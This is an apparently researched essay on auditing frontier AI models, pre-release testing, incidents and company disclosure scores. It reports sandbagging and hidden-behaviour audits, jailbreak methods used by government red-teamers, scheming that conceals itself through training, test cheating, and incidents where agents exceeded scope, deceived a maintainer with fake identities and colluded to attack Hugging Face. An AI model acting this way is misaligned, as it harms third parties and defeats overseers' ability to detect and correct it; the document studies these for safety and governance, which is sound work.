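Deeper access helped less in a game about sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform deliberately on some tests by imitating a weaker model. It also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the investigators.

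The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and mislabelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then had up to 80 more person-hours, when they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

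However, training was more useful, because a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, and can train it briefly and measure what it can do afterwards. Taylor and colleagues caution that the planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than the kind a model develops by itself.

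### AI agents as auditors

A team of people can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started using AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested three such agents on models including the one from the 2025 game.

Sheshadri and colleagues went further by building 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model repeatedly with different tools. It had ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

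The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with its best tool. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied pieces of text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. These continuations can reveal things a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

Tools that looked inside the models did worse overall. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to audit, but on average lowered it for the models trained most strongly against confessing. One tool altered a model's internal state to make it more honest. The success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

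Information about a model's internals is much easier to use when the auditor knows what to look for, which explains the apparent conflict between these results and the lie-detection study, in which one hidden layer helped so much. The probe in that study had trained on labelled examples of the fault it was looking for, whereas the agent had to work out what the fault was.

The agent also used its tools badly. It never used the simpler version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the investigations where it had that version. More capable agents or human experts might get more out of the same access.

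The best tools in this experiment count as black-box, but they need more than an ordinary chat window. The auditor must be able to remove the chat format, write the beginning of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's next message. A developer could offer "black-box access" and still block all of these.

### What the experiments leave out

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in several ways. Averaged across tools, the agent found them 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours would also help find natural ones. Researchers are trying to make their test models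 more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of realism correlated with how easy the models were to audit, but it did not show that one caused the other.

The models in these experiments are also small or openly available. Fairness and swapped answers have so far been studied only in tiny classifiers, so the finding that fairness audits need little access may not hold for a frontier model that writes essays or screens job applicants in conversation.

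The highest level of access in Goyal and colleagues' study is also lower than what Casper and colleagues call white-box access. The probe could read the hidden layers, but it could not train the model, use its weights to search for inputs that cause failures, or draw on training data or internal documents. The study therefore shows that reading more layers can soon stop helping, but it does not show whether the same is true of deeper kinds of access.

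Finally, the experiments did not involve a real company that could obstruct the audit. The developer in the swapped-answer task cheats in one fixed way, and the researchers could give the probe whatever they wanted. A real developer can delay, limit the questions or withhold a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

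### One access level for every audit

A law that guaranteed only black-box access would be enough for some fairness audits. But an auditor who saw only final decisions could not detect swapped answers, and one who could not train the model might badly underestimate the capabilities of a sandbagging model. A law that required full access for every audit would avoid these failures, but developers would have to expose more of their secrets even when the extra access barely helped the auditor.

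Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power needed for each kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and intended level of assurance. The experiments support this approach but don't yet provide reliable numbers for it, because how much data could substitute for access varied greatly among just four language models.

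A flexible rule would also let a developer argue for the minimum at the start of every audit. Casper and colleagues warn that today's black-box audits could become the accepted standard simply because they came first. A legal minimum with a right to ask for more would reduce this risk. The minimum could include a large number of queries, word probabilities and control over the prompt format. For tests of dangerous abilities, it would also include permission to train the model. The published results should describe the auditor's access, because a finding of no fault means little if readers don't know what the auditor could examine.

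The case for accepting more data in place of access is weakest when the auditor doesn't know what kind of fault to expect. Goyal and colleagues could calculate how much extra data makes up for less access because they had chosen the fault in advance and had thousands of labelled examples.

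## What tests before release have caught and missed

Researchers can score an auditor on faults they planted themselves. But when a developer or a government tests a new model, nobody knows in advance what faults it has, so the tests can only be judged by what they caught and what went wrong afterwards.

### Kinds of test

The cheapest tests are questions with known answers and tasks that a computer can mark, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a simulated network. Evaluators often get past a model's refusals by using a version trained to answer any request. OpenAI gave outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of its models with and without safety measures, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

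In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards. The worst flaw they can find is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them for almost any harmful request. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights also has to consider attackers who retrain the model. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead, and changed the procedure in response.

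Trials with human participants measure whether people do better with a model than without it. They are slow and expensive, so developers often rely on expert judgement instead. OpenAI had biologists try their own scenarios on a model that never refuses, then score how much it would help a novice. These scores are informed opinions, because no novices took part.

Other tests measure what a model tends to do unprompted, such as lie, cheat or exceed its instructions. These tendencies can also distort tests of ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

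### Faults that government testers found

In September 2025 Anthropic described how AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had attacked successive versions of its safeguards, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of just patching the weakness.

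OpenAI published a similar account that month. AISI had sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with an attack on the AI model itself could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the system before release, but it found these flaws in the released product.

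Outsiders clearly found serious faults that the developers had missed. But these accounts come mostly from the developers, who choose what to publish, and fixing a fault reveals little about how many remain. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### A hacking test that fell early

Capability tests have given some clear warnings. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts.

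AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. It told models to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in the fictional company's research division, and gave them no further guidance. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

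AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

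The conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. But better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' performance. The result therefore shows a serious ability, but doesn't show that the models could defeat a company whose defenders were watching.

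Another evaluator's results look less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on one set of tests, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. A reader who saw only the Elite result might have concluded that well-defended systems were still safe from the model.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, and the public learned of the result about two weeks later. The result did not completely surprise OpenAI, which had already put both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk.

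### What a clean result means

When a model breaks into a network, that proves it can do so, at least under those conditions, but it is much harder to prove that a model will not do something.

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. If people use the model ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean up to about 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials.

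Even this assumes the trials resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions reveal much less than 3,000 different questions. Attackers also search for an input that works and may then share it with thousands of people, so a failure that was very rare in testing can quickly become common.

It takes far fewer trials to show that an attack usually works. If all 12 of 12 break-in attempts succeed, we can infer with the same level of confidence that the success rate is at least 78% under the test's conditions.

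### When tests and outcomes disagree

Question-based tests in biology had suggested that AI models could greatly help with laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, created by the nonprofit SecureBio and others, covers practical problems in virology experiments. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

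*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models' knowledge of biology helps novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. They attempted tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

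The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic benefit for novices in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

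The trial also provides evidence only about the models of that time. It ran for eight weeks, and the results came out about six months later, after developers had released stronger models. The most realistic test is too slow to use before each release, so developers have to rely on quicker tests that may exaggerate the danger.

Quick tests can also miss a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The update had scored well on automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

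Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Why testing at release can be too late

Developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before they release it, and may never release it at all. This internal deployment can give the model access to the company's code, computers and research. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during that period.

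In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI has since described an alignment evaluation the model had to pass before staff could use it, and monitoring of everything the model did internally.

Late tests can also be rushed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four, and had to narrow its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

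Testing can itself cause an incident. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving them open access to the internet and with the developers' filters switched off. In ten of the runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the worst case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour lasted from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic. AISI stopped the runs within an hour, but it had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

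The test's design partly caused the misbehavior. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs without that error, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1, it had added live monitoring and tighter internet controls and could resume most of its testing.

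The exercise revealed a tendency that AISI had not been looking for. AISI has since run simulations to test for this tendency, and GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Apollo's case for checking training runs

Testing could start much earlier. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wants outsiders to examine how developers train their models as well as the finished product. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

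Apollo argues that a finished model can hide scheming only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave without being caught and its reasoning is too obscure for people to work out how it would act in other situations. Both might develop during training. A model that misbehaves clumsily early on may be corrected until it misbehaves only when nobody can catch it. It may also stop writing out a line of reasoning once that reasoning becomes routine, especially if the developer rewards short answers.

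A developer could make this worse without meaning to. Suppose its staff find alarming reasoning in a partly trained model and respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. After enough rounds, the model may have learned to write its reasoning differently but still behave the same way. Each correction could be sensible on its own, and a tester who saw only the final model would not know how many the developer had made.

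The proposal has three tiers of access:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Outsiders test saved copies of the partly trained model, known as checkpoints. They can do this directly or send the developer a fixed set of tests to run.
- **Data inspections.** They examine the examples, tasks and reward signals used in training, and the model's attempts at the tasks. This can show whether training rewarded bad behaviour and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or a pressure found across hundreds of tasks.
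- **Process reviews.** The developer gives them a record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

One objection is that only the model people end up using can hurt them. If an early checkpoint used slurs and the final model does not, the earlier fault hardly matters. In a longer version of the essay, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accepts this only for faults that are easy to test for at the end. He thinks scheming would more likely than not be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect afterwards, though he says he is very uncertain.

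Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, finds it somewhat more plausible that models might arrive at hidden goals by reasoning while in use than during training. A review of the training run could miss such goals. Meinke replies that a model would struggle to work out both a stable hidden goal and an accurate picture of its overseers by reasoning alone.

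Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting what leaves them. But an evaluator could remember a new training method after reading a few sentences about it. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Developers will also hesitate to open their training runs to inexperienced evaluators, who cannot gain experience without access. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea.

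Some evidence suggests that training deserves more scrutiny. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that OpenAI found increasing rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that the behaviour was then reinforced. The outside investigation of the break-in did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic monitors training internally but has acknowledged failing to catch some faulty training tasks in time.

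Apollo has also tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, an earlier checkpoint sided with the system that graded it, against the developer's wishes, 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. This shows that outsiders can track a worrying tendency through training. Because the tendency grew, it is not an example of evidence that disappears before release.

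### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

Defenders of early testing can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a flawed test is still better than none. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. The reply is convincing when a test finds a problem, because a developer can fix one jailbreak even if the testers missed ten others.

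A test is less convincing when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would detect that ability 60% of the time. After a clean result, the chance is still about 4%. This is useful to know, but its effect on safety depends on what the developer does next.

Suppose also that a safeguard would prevent 80% of the disasters that the ability would otherwise cause. A developer that keeps the safeguard and runs no test faces a 2% chance of disaster. If it runs the test, cancels the release of any model that fails, and keeps the safeguard on the others, the chance falls to 0.8%. But if it removes the safeguard whenever a model passes, the chance rises to 4%, twice as high as with no test.

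Early tests also have to be worth the expense and risk. Apollo's simplest proposal is for a developer to run an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints. This should be cheap, and it reveals few secrets and need not delay a release, so it would be worth trying even if it seldom found anything. The case for giving outsiders access to training data is less settled, because it depends on whether they would find dangers that tests of the finished model miss.

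## Scores of company disclosure and surveys of opinion

Most people learn about a developer's safety tests only from what the developer publishes. Several research groups score those publications, and others survey experts and the public about what developers should do.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others can build on, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones. A team led from Stanford University has published three editions since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest, in which 34 questions concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its use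 after release. Each question is worth one point.

The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven agreed, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average final score was 41. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than ordinary users do. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI 14.

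Companies disclosed most about safeguards for customers who build on their models (75% of the available points) and about their usage policies (69%). They disclosed least about the make-up of their training data (15%), how people use their models (25%) and computing power (26%).

The companies scored 32% on risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk tests at release. Only IBM provided enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether the answers were in a model's training data.

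Six companies appear in all three editions:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Changes in method explain some of this rise and fall. In 2024, companies wrote their own reports for the first time and revealed new information on about 17 questions each. In 2025, the team replaced more than half of the questions, made others stricter, and left only nine unchanged.

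There is better evidence that some companies stopped publishing particular facts. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the energy it used in training, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. The share of contacted companies that agreed to take part by writing a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

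### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For the fourth edition of its index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

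Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that category. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

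The table lists the institute's grades alongside the Stanford scores for the same companies. The risk and safeguard columns show the share of points each company earned for disclosing risks and the steps it took to reduce them.

| | Stanford total, 2025 | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 80% | C |
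| Google | 41 | 20% | 40% | C |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | 0% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | 0% | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | F |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 20% | F |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 20% | F |

Google's total score from Stanford is higher than OpenAI's, but OpenAI disclosed much more about risks and safeguards. The scores for those topics are more useful than the total to someone worried about catastrophic misuse, because a point for reporting water use adds as much to the total as a point for reporting a risk test.

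The Safety Index has a different weakness, as its grades partly reflect the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. A company with good safety practices could lose marks on both.

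### Promises compared with public evidence

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models with outside experts and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

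The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some companies may have kept their security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies also hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

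Such checks can prompt disclosure. By the time of the 2025 transparency index, 8 of its 13 companies described how they protected their model weights, some for the first time in response to the index. The two projects share researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the California report, so their similar conclusions are not fully independent.

Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 54%, three times the median score. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had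 kept them.

Companies also revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions and checked whether each company's own account of a revision would tell readers what had changed. For 64% of the significant changes, the account did not make clear both what had changed and whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. This share was about 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. For 30% of the significant changes, the account did not mention the change at all.

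The exact figures call for some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. But a simple remedy for the problem is to publish a copy of the framework with every change marked, as Anthropic has done since version 2.2 of its own.

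### What system cards say about tests

A system card may report a score without enough detail for readers to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The criteria include reporting how many questions a test had and how well human experts did on it.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose because they were among the most detailed available. The results varied from test to test even within a report. For their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question or a concrete description of the evidence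 that would have changed its conclusions.

The omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested that o3 was no better at it. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators used their recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, but only readers who knew the test well would have seen why it mattered.

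Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model scored higher than experts on three of six tests and roughly level with them on the other three.

These reports predate the standard, which McCaslin helped write, so the grades measure how far the companies were from one group's idea of good reporting. System cards have changed since then, but still differ greatly between companies. In *GPT 5.5* (April 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. He thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks, but he relied partly on other people's experience of it because he doubted the tests would have revealed a new danger.

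### Late and missing cards

Google took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the meantime, it told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model.

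xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but at that point outsiders had no results to examine.

Google and OpenAI both based their defences on definitions. The companies had promised the White House to report on "all new significant model public releases". Transformer notes that some people argue this did not oblige them to publish the report on the day of release. Public access to an "experimental" model carries much the same risks as access to a finished one, so Google's defence is weak if the card is meant to inform the people exposed to those risks. OpenAI's defence is more reasonable for a model that is clearly less capable than one it has already documented, but readers still need some evidence of this.

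### What a disclosure score measures

A disclosure score measures what a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A developer could therefore raise its score by falsely reporting that its model had passed a test.

A high score also does not mean that a model is safe. A company might have excellent safeguards but disclose little about them, or disclose in detail that it has none. IBM leads the Stanford index with a model that cost about $10 million to develop and is far less capable than the leading frontier models.

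Scoring can also reward volume. A checklist that gave a point for every documented test would rank a developer that described ten easy tests well above one that described two difficult ones, although the second might know much more about its model. The Stanford index avoids the crudest form of this problem by asking whether a company has disclosed each item, but it still rewards effort put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could reveal unpublished information. IBM copied the format of the index team's sample answers in almost all of its report.

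*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for summarising published test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. Researchers call this "safetywashing", meaning that a company improves the appearance of safety without making anything safer. The surgeons and restaurant inspectors in earlier disclosure schemes could similarly improve a number without improving what it measured.

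The scores are more useful for showing which information is missing across the industry and which omissions are a choice. When one company publishes something without apparent harm, its competitors have to explain why they can't do the same. This argument is weaker when the competitor has more to lose. IBM can reveal how it trained a small open model more easily than Anthropic can reveal how it trained Claude. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions.

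### Whether visibility brings accountability

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people who can see inside a system don't necessarily understand it or have the power to change it. A company can hide an important fact among harmless details. Disclosure can also shift the work of oversight onto individuals who lack the time and expertise for it. If nothing happens after a company reveals bad behaviour, people may become more cynical without being any better protected.

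Much of this applies to system cards. Few readers could have worked out why the format of the virology test mattered, and a customer who did could have done nothing about it except choose another model.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a published commitment gives other people something to check and enforce. In August 2025, for example, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without proper documentation. Google said it was fulfilling them. Regulators can also act against a company whose public statements deceive consumers, and laws in California and the European Union now attach duties to safety frameworks.

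The reply works best for specific commitments. "We will publish the results of biological weapons tests on the day of release" is easy to check, unlike "we will take appropriate measures". It also depends on whether a company can change the promise without outsiders noticing. When four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause, outsiders could see it because the pledges were public, but the companies did not restore them after reviewers criticized the change.

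### What experts recommend

Two surveys asked experts about a wide range of safety measures. Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to take part in the survey for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), and 51 did. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. About 98% agreed that the companies should commission outside audits of their models, and the same share agreed that they should test for dangerous capabilities and assess risks before release.

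These figures are weak evidence of priorities, because participants on average agreed with all 50 statements and did not have to choose between them. The researchers also chose whom to invite, so the survey can't establish what AI experts in general believed. Its most informative result may be that company employees shared the enthusiasm for outside audits, even though their employers would have to pay for them.

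In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge how much each of 27 measures would reduce particular risks and whether it was technically feasible. The experts came from AI safety and from fields that AI might affect, such as critical infrastructure, elections, and biological and nuclear security. They also chose their preferred combination of measures, which forced them to set priorities.

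The three measures that stood out were pre-release third-party audits, pre-release risk assessments, and reporting safety incidents together with sharing security information. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four areas of risk, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination. This is better evidence that experts favour outside checks over the alternatives.

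The survey is still evidence about what experts believe. In 2024 nobody had measured how much an audit of a frontier model reduces the risk of a catastrophe, so the experts had to reason from theory, other industries and their own experience. Experts can share a mistaken belief for years, as they did about Los Angeles's restaurant grades. Some of those surveyed also work in AI safety, and might benefit if companies had to buy more of it.

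More recent surveys have covered broader questions. In a survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American AI experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. These figures suggest that both groups want more oversight, but they don't show which kind.

### What the public wants

In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults who should carry out safety tests on AI. About 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies themselves. Gallup also asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. The second question is more informative than most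 survey questions because it mentions a trade-off.

In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 87% of the British adults surveyed supported a law that would require developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. The campaign group Control AI, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, commissioned the poll.

Wording can change poll results considerably. In 2024, polls conducted for supporters of California's SB 1047 found large majorities in favour of the bill. A poll conducted for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it as creating a new agency and exposing small startups to huge fines. In that poll, more people opposed the bill than supported it. Most respondents had probably not thought about the bill before, so they were reacting largely to the description.

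Polls can still provide evidence that a policy is legitimate. The public would bear much of the harm from a serious AI failure, so its preference for independent testers over companies matters even if few respondents could explain how a test works. The polls also suggest that politicians who require independent testing would face little public opposition, and that a credible auditor's approval might help a company win people's trust.

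Opinion surveys can't show that independent tests would find the dangers people fear. A large majority could support testers who lack the access or skill to find a serious fault. The policy in the British question also required proof of safety, which testers cannot currently provide for any frontier model. Politicians who cited the 87% to support ordinary pre-release testing would be offering considerably less than the public said it wanted.

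## Completed outside reviews inside AI companies

A few of the independent checks that experts and the public favour have now taken place inside leading AI developers. The most detailed account of such a check concerns a security incident at OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began messaging each other, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate.

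Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned a two-day review at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there over three visits. They published their findings on August 26, and they describe how they conducted the review in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

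The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

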